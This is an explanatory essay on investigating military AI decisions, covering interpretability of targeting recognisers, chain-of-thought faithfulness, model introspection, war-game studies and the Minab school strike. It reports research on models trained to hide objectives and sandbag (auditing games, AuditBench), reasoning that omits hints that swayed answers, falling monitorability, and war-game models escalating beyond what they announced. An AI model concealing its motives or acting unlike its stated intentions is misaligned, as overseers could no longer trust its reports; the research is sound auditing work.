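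Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published diagrams simplify the graphs further, in ways the researchers call subjective. An investigator with the same success rate would have a partial explanation for about one strike in four and nothing useful to report on the rest.

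### Why explanations of mistakes are harder

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. They test this by replacing activity in the rest of the network with activity from other inputs and seeing whether the behaviour remains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, and few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient.

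People usually call in an investigator after a mistake, and circuits are much worse at explaining mistakes than correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a small language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In one standard test, four published or automatically found circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the sentences the model got wrong, the circuits mostly gave the correct answer. Suppose a drone destroyed a lorry because its recogniser mistook the lorry for a launcher. A circuit like these would show how the recogniser identifies launchers, but it would classify the lorry correctly and so would not explain the mistake.

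Zhang and colleagues repaired one circuit by restoring 63 omitted components out of more than 3,500 candidates. On fresh sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The missing causes were therefore in the network, but the usual way of checking a circuit had not revealed their omission. The gap between how well circuits reproduced correct answers and errors was smaller on some other tasks, and in one case it disappeared. Part of the gap arises because mistakes are often near-ties, so any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer.

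The check can mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing everything outside a circuit puts it in conditions that don't normally occur. They found that the standard score can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. The same worry applies to the patched drone, because a real photograph might never produce that mixture of internal states. The engineer should therefore also test the "net" feature on real pictures of lorries with and without nets.

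### Searching for a planted motive

Researchers can test these methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. A weapons buyer could run a similar test. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

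This result is weaker evidence for internal methods than it appears. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools that could win this kind of game worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. Marks, who took part in the research, also noted that an ordinary search of the data by meaning did well. Someone investigating a weapon might not have its training data, and if they did, such a search might be enough without interpretability tools.

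Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. An AI agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if one of them was right.

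The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internal states helped on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent perform slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

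One internal tool, which altered the model's activations to make its answers more honest, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models' answers often included false confessions of misbehaviour, so the agent wasted time on false leads. In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't interpret it correctly. A stronger agent would probably handle both problems better. But the hidden behaviours came from narrow, deliberate training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

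A newer method puts activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to write a description of an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Anthropic tried this on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

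That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the failure rate is still 85% or more. The descriptions can also be false. One claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and seeks independent evidence before relying on them.

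### What carries over to weapons

Among military software, the image recogniser on a drone may be the most promising case for these methods. It is small enough for an engineer to run thousands of patching experiments overnight, and if the image from the strike still exists, she can edit it to test each result.

Her work would be easier still if a recent argument about image networks is correct. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread a neuron in an early network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The last layer of that early network had almost no readable neurons.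 Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in networks with later design improvements but the same size and training data.

He presents this as a working hypothesis, and other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure concerns models far larger than anything on a munition, so it may not hold for a drone. But even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an engineer would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce 0.93. A neuron that responds to V shapes, for example, could respond to both a launcher's rails and a roof.

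Learned control policies are harder to explain because they make a series of decisions, each of which changes the drone's next sensor input. A policy that chooses an action ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute flight. Patching can show why the policy turned east at 5:31, given its input at that moment. Engineers would have to run the patched policy through the rest of the mission in a simulator to show that this turn led to the attack at 5:40. Policies with a memory are even harder to explain, because the internal state that influenced an action may have formed minutes earlier.

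Large language models used in headquarters are the hardest to examine fully. Lindsey and colleagues needed one to two hours to get an overall picture of one prompt, plus time for follow-up experiments, and the Dallas prompt was a single line. A request about targets might include 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's newer method generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical for long transcripts. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one activation for every token of that request would take 15 million tokens. In practice, an investigator could examine only the passages that she already suspected.

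A sample might be enough for some questions. Anthropic used its method to look for signs that a model was treating a task as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. It found such signs on 26% of the problems in one popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. An investigator could similarly check whether a model had treated a real request about targets as an exercise. She would still need to confirm by experiment that this had changed the model's recommendation.

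### Who holds the weights

Nearly all the methods described here require the model's weights. Computing Shapley values requires only running a recogniser on edited images, but integrated gradients, probes, autoencoders and patching all need the network's internal numbers. A company that sells access to a large model usually keeps the weights on its own computers. After a strike, the military would have to ask that company to run the analysis, perhaps on a version it had since retired, and the company would have an interest in what the analysis found.

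How useful access to a model's internals is depends on the fault. The agent in *AuditBench* did best with tools that didn't need it. But Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A buyer can't know in advance which kind of fault its weapon will have.

It can, however, settle access in the contract. The contract could require the company to preserve every version that the military uses, admit engineers with the right clearance, and deposit a copy of the weights with a third party. It should also cover the training data, which helped so much in the auditing games. Models with downloadable weights avoid part of the problem, and Anthropic has released its description tool for several of them, but this doesn't give an investigator the models' training data.

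### Direct evidence or a persuasive story

Supporters of interpretability argue that internals are the only direct evidence of a system's reasons. Test scores could not distinguish recogniser A from recogniser B, and a language model's written account may leave out the real cause. The formatting differences that Smith and colleagues found show that internal features can suggest a shortcut nobody had listed. Marks adds that engineers may be able to find and remove a wrong cue inside the network when nobody can collect pictures that separate it from the right one, as when every launcher the enemy owns is under a net.

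This is partly right. The word "direct" fits the activations, which are an exact record of what the network computed. But calling one of them "net" is an interpretation, and so is the decision to draw five boxes and leave out thousands of small influences. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which audited ten papers in the field, argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

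A partial account that looks complete may be worse than none if it ends an investigation. Suppose the engineer shows a court a diagram in which "net" leads to "launcher" and then to "attack". Patching supports each arrow, so the diagram is accurate but incomplete. The recogniser may have identified a launcher only because there was also dust in the air, and the drone may have been over that road only because of an outdated map. The judges might reasonably take the chain as complete and stop asking questions. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method will miss the computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a fault is weak evidence that the model has none.

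Internal evidence is most convincing when it leads to a prediction that is then tested outside the network. An engineer who has found a "net" feature can predict which of 200 new lorries the drone will attack, write the list down, and fly the drone past them. She can also report how much of the score her account leaves unexplained. The trials with planted faults would measure whether investigators with access to internals name the right cause more often than those without it. Given the results from *AuditBench*, a buyer shouldn't assume they will.

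### Models built to be readable

Engineers can instead design a recogniser whose decisions people can follow. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) does this for radar. It breaks a network's features into scattering centres, the parts of an object that reflect radar strongly, such as a corner or a flat plate. It then multiplies each part's strength by a weight and adds the results to get the score. With invented numbers, a corner might contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, a plate 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a tube 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for a total of 0.93. An investigator can read off each contribution without estimating it afterwards.

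*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies a similar approach to ordinary photographs, using a classifier that keeps the contribution of each image patch separate. The classifier's heat maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so the maps pass the check that some older methods failed. Another design, the concept bottleneck network, scores concepts that people chose, such as tracks, rails and turret, and then bases its output on those scores alone.

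All of these methods still rely partly on an opaque network. An investigator can see that "rails: 0.8" raised the score, but that number comes from a trained rail recogniser, which may also respond to ladders. A patch-based classifier can show that the upper half of the vehicle mattered, but not whether the net or what it covers made the difference. The radar method reportedly achieved accurate recognition on four collections of images, which is encouraging, but radar networks can score well on such collections by using the background.

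Readable models can also limit what a weapon learns. If nobody puts nets on the list of concepts, the drone can't use them explicitly, though its score for "rails" might still rise whenever a net is present. If nets are on the list, reviewers can see their weight before the drone flies. If a net counted for more than launch rails, they could ask the manufacturer to justify the weight or retrain the recogniser, without waiting for a lorry to be destroyed.

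## Asking a language model for its reasons

An officer who uses a language model can get an explanation by asking it why it made a recommendation, without tracing features or editing pictures. Armed forces have been interested in such models for several years. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 news report that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them for military planning in a simulated conflict.

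In a hypothetical case, an officer gives a model a dozen intelligence reports and asks which of three buildings is an enemy headquarters, adding that a colonel already favours one of them, a warehouse. The model recommends the warehouse and cites a report of heavy radio traffic there. An investigator would want to know whether the radio traffic report or the colonel's opinion led to the recommendation.

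### Reasoning before and after the decision

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model computes each new word from the text so far, this reasoning can affect the recommendation. An explanation that the officer requests afterwards comes too late to do so. The model writes it by continuing a conversation that already contains the reports, the recommendation and the question "why?". It is likely to give a good argument for choosing the warehouse, whether or not that argument influenced the choice. The software may also have deleted the chain of thought by then.

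Even reasoning written before an answer may not have produced it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the request affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the request can also affect the answer directly.

One test is whether the written reasoning is necessary for the answer. An engineer could change "heavy radio traffic" to "no radio traffic" in the chain of thought and let the model finish. If it still recommends the warehouse, that sentence probably made little difference. Another test is whether the reasoning is sufficient to determine the answer, but reasoning can pass this test without being the cause. If the colonel's note had already determined the model's choice and the model then wrote a persuasive argument for the warehouse, a reader of that argument would pick the warehouse too.

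Engineers don't always make this distinction. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 27 papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought and found that 17 treated them as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

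Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail are not good reasons to trust a model's explanation.

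Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, including several that were current in early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave a rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about particular hints:

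| What the hint contained | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's supposed opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data that included an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader supposedly expected | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer supposedly taken from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

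The professor's row probably differs so much because the word search counted any mention of him, while Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. Models seem to have mentioned him nearly every time, but often not as a reason for the answer. Similarly, the chain of thought about the warehouse might mention that the colonel favours it, but base the argument entirely on the radio traffic. An investigator who searched the text for "colonel" would find the mention and might wrongly conclude that the model had disclosed his influence.

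The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by Sonnet 4's count and first by the other count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have changed. A buyer who wanted to put a faithfulness rate in a contract would also have to specify the hints and the judge.

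The reasoning is usually more informative than the answer the user sees. In a rough word count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases where it influenced the model. An officer who reads only the recommendation can therefore miss much that investigators could find in the reasoning. But with many of the newest commercial models, customers see only a summary of the reasoning, so a military would have to negotiate access to the full text.

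Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments make models' explanations look less faithful than they are. They say an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought flagged by the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing models to generate more text raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. These results are a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but if the colonel's note decided the matter, an account that omits it is still a poor one for an investigator.

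### When the model needs the text

A person can multiply 7 by 8 in their head, but most people need paper to multiply 4,817 by 2,936. What they write in the second case is much more likely to show how they got the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies this idea to language models in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a narrative about the model's thinking. METR's experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even though it leaves things out.

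Emmons and colleagues tested the same idea by making hints harder to use. When a hint simply named an answer, models often followed it without mentioning it. When using the hint required real computation, they chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they did without a hint. This suggests that models can't easily do difficult work without writing it down.

The colonel's note is an easy hint, because a model can favour the building he named without any intermediate steps. Planning for six aircraft with different speeds and fuel loads would be more like the long multiplication, which does need them. Investigators should therefore trust a chain of thought more as an account of how a model worked out a complicated plan than as evidence that no simple bias affected the plan.

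This advantage may be shrinking as models improve. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI also said that the model could now complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things, including faithfulness scores, and found that none of the three leading companies reports all five.

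Training can also make a model's stated reasons less informative. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for writing certain things may teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. A military that penalised every mention of senior officers' opinions could end up with a model that still followed those opinions without mentioning them.

### Whether models can report their own internal states

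If the officer asks the model whether the colonel's note influenced its recommendation, the model can answer reliably only if it is capable of introspection, which means correctly reporting its own internal states. This ability is difficult to test because the model was trained on many human descriptions of thinking and can imitate them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word such as "dust", then added that pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

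A correct detection is therefore much better evidence than a denial. If an engineer injected a concept in 50 of 100 trials, the model would correctly report about ten. Of the other 90 trials, about 40 would also contain an injection. A model that denies being influenced by the colonel's note could easily be wrong in the same way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint in a question to answer it while writing that they saw no hints.

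The answer also depends on how the engineer asks. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a smaller model a simple question, an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but that better prompts helped greatly. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask about will probably learn less than these experimenters did.

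Reports of intention are also easy to distort. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model answered that the word was intentional. The second answer depended on the model's internal state, which is a kind of introspection, but it was still false. The people who defended photographs they had not chosen made a similar mistake.

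The wider evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Results from Binder and colleagues suggest that a model has information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

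### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful without describing every internal step, as long as it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a question about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

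(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of the 30 possible percentage points of improvement, a score of 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other, sometimes stronger, models that had given the same answer. This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of itself contains more information than an outsider's guess.

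However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle. The principle sounded reasonable and fitted the first choice, so nobody could have found the problem without the second question.

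### Reasons given in war games

Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a model wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions for aggression, and GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one in any of the main scenarios.

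GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, wrote before one nuclear attack that a rival's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security. It said it aimed to remove that threat and establish Red's dominance in the region. It also announced the attack, so the reasoning and the action matched. But the text doesn't show which aim mattered, or whether the rival's weapons mattered at all. To find out, someone would have to remove those weapons from the prompt and run the same turn many times.

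A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack. Such a model mainly imitates the text it was trained on, so the line could reflect the sort of thing people write online rather than what led the model to choose the attack.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games designed to separate words from actions. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

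The models often did not act as they had publicly said they would. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy and quotes a passage in which he thinks Claude acknowledged it. In that passage, Claude explains why it went further than it expected its opponent to go, which is not quite the same as explaining why it went further than it had announced. Its motive is therefore less certain than the pattern, which is well documented.

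The reasons a model gives in one situation can also be a poor guide to how it will act in another. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote of keeping "nuclear thresholds distant", acted with restraint and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and escalated far more. An analyst who had read its reasoning in the games without a deadline would probably have expected restraint in the others. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully isolate their effect.

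A stated doubt does not guarantee caution. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. The doubt may have kept it from doing something worse, or it may have had no effect. Engineers could test this by deleting the sentence that states the doubt and having the model continue its reasoning from there many times.

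Payne's game also shows why investigators need a log of what the model chose as well as what happened. In a few cases, the software replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to simulate an accident. GPT-5.2 once chose a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. Anyone who compared the stated reason with the outcome would think the reason was false. One of the paper's footnotes wrongly lists all-out war as the model's choice.

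The reasons given in both studies therefore show what the models wrote and how well it matched what they did. These reasons are also worth testing in experiments. But they don't show that a model would have acted differently if a stated reason had been absent, or that it would give that reason the same weight in a real war.

### How to question a model

The investigator of the warehouse recommendation can do better than read its stated reasons, because she can run the same model on altered requests. She needs the original chain of thought as well as the usual records for a replay. She could then proceed as follows:

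1. Ask before. Rerun the request with an instruction to give reasons before the recommendation and to state what would change it. Do this many times. This instruction may itself change the recommendation, so she should also run the original request unchanged.
2. Ask after. In separate copies of the original conversation, ask which information mattered most. Nobody can question a human witness twice without the first interview affecting the second, but each copy of the model starts fresh. The wording should be neutral, because a model may simply agree with a leading question about the colonel.
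3. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reports, the buildings' names and the colonel's opinion.
4. Remove the stated reason. Replace the report of radio traffic with a dull one of similar length and see whether the recommendation changes.
5. Compare with the record. Check that the report existed, that the model received it before making its recommendation, and that it said what the model claimed.

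With invented numbers, 100 runs of each version might give these results:

| Request | Runs that recommend the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Reports in a different order | 79 |
| No report of radio traffic | 76 |
| No note from the colonel | 22 |

The margin of error for a difference between two rows is about 11 percentage points either way. Removing the radio traffic made no detectable difference, but removing the colonel's note lowered the rate by 58 percentage points. The stated reason is therefore a poor explanation, even if it appeared before and after every recommendation.

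The investigator could also ask the model which small change to the request would have led it to a different building, then make that change and run the request again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at suggesting changes that alter their answers. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. If a suggested change doesn't alter the answer, the model's account of what it relies on is wrong.

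### What agreement supports

Suppose instead that the results had pointed to the radio traffic. The model cited it before and after, the colonel's note made no difference, removing the report cut the rate from 80 to 15, and the record confirmed that the report had arrived in time. The investigator could then reasonably conclude that the recommendation depended heavily on that report, at least for this request and others much like it.

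Of these checks, agreement between the model's accounts before and after acting is the weakest evidence, because the model may have copied the second account from the first. Removing the stated reason to see whether the action changes is the strongest check, but it can mislead, as with the drone's net, if another cue would have been enough by itself.

Even full agreement wouldn't reveal how the network turned the report into a recommendation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that evidence about behaviour and evidence about internals don't always match. In one study, a monitor could tell which answers an authority's hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, on security vulnerabilities, the researchers found internal states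 that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

The result may also not hold under a deadline or with a different kind of target, and a model that recognises the reruns as a test may behave differently in them. The radio traffic could have come from a hospital. The model's account of its reasons would then be accurate, but the investigator would have to ask the people who wrote and checked the report why nobody had noticed the source.

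## Explaining a strike that people and AI decided together

The language model could only recommend the warehouse as a target. An officer had to accept the recommendation, someone had to assign an aircraft, and a crew had to release the weapon. Before the recommendation, people had written the intelligence reports, and other software may have sorted them. An investigator who knew why the model recommended the warehouse would therefore know only part of why the strike happened.

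### From sensor to weapon

The path from a first observation to an explosion is often called the targeting chain. Armed forces divide it up in different ways, but most versions include these links:

| Link | What happens | What investigators need to ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A satellite photographs a building, or an antenna picks up a call | What did it record, and when? |
| Database | An analyst or a program files the building as military | What was the evidence, and when did anyone last check it? |
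| Nomination | Software or an analyst proposes the building as a target | Which entries and readings led to the proposal? |
| Ranking | Software or staff put the proposed targets in order | What put this one above the others? |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | What did she see, how long did she have, and what did she check for herself? |
| Weapon release | A crew fires at the coordinates | Did the weapon hit the place they aimed at, and could anyone have stopped it? |

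Each link needs a record much like the drone's. The links can be years apart, as when a database entry from 2012 leads to a one-minute approval in 2026. Information also gets lost between links. The analyst had a photograph, the database holds the words "naval barracks", and the ranking program turns those words into a number. When the commander sees the target, she may have no sign that the target's selection rests on one old photograph.

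Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, thinks this is a legal problem as well as a practical one. He argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a commander has to verify that a target is military and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both are hard if she doesn't know what information led to the recommendation or how the software weighed it. She could sometimes verify a target without knowing this, for instance by sending a drone to look at the building. But that takes time, and armed forces buy the software in large part to save time.

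### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile and that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

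Within two weeks, American military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was probably responsible, officials told reporters. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that the reported findings attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* cites a Bloomberg report that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Better information was easy to find, because the school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

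The fullest published findings come from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up. According to the Associated Press report in CP24's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missile hit the target somebody had set for it, and the mistake happened earlier in the chain.

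President Trump said in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school. This can be true even if the mission is right, because planners can aim at a building without knowing it is a school. The mission still found that the United States had acted recklessly and that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It had "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Recklessness is also generally not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court.

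The old database entry may not fully explain the strike. According to the mission, as reported by Reuters in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it well enough. Other coverage of the mission's findings doesn't mention the commander. Both causes could have contributed, with the old entry making the building look military and the intelligence about the commander making it look urgent. Updating the database would fix the first problem, but the second would require better checks on new intelligence.

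CNN's three anonymous sources blame the approval stage, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. The Pentagon has not published anything that would confirm or refute this account.

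### Whether AI contributed

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir helps develop, is a decision-support system that combines surveillance and other intelligence to help staff find and assess targets. Maven helped American forces identify targets for the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before it began. It isn't clear whether the school was one of them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

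None of this establishes that software proposed the school. The investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times, but their answer is not public. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed that his forces use AI to process large amounts of data and said that people make the final decisions. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* describes AI's involvement at Minab as unconfirmed.

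An old database entry could explain the strike without any AI, since a planner with a paper file from 2012 could have made the same mistake. Maven might still have contributed in at least three ways. It might have passed the old entry on, ranked the school highly for some further reason, or produced so many targets that staff had little time to check each one. People might also have overridden a correct warning from software. If CNN's sources are correct and the platform with the alerts was part of Maven or supplied it with data, the software performed better than its users in this respect.

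The Pentagon's response doesn't settle the matter either. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell military buildings from civilian ones. These changes don't show that Maven was at fault, because a military would have good reason to add such checks even if only the databases had been wrong. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in those databases, so the same entry could mislead another program or planner.

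On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. They could speak with authority about how such systems might fail, but none represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not establish what happened at Minab.

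Senators have also asked whether too few people were checking. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly told Cooper that, as he understood it, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Cooper said the investigation was continuing, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office. A larger team might have noticed the school, but nobody has shown that the target would have gone to that team for review.

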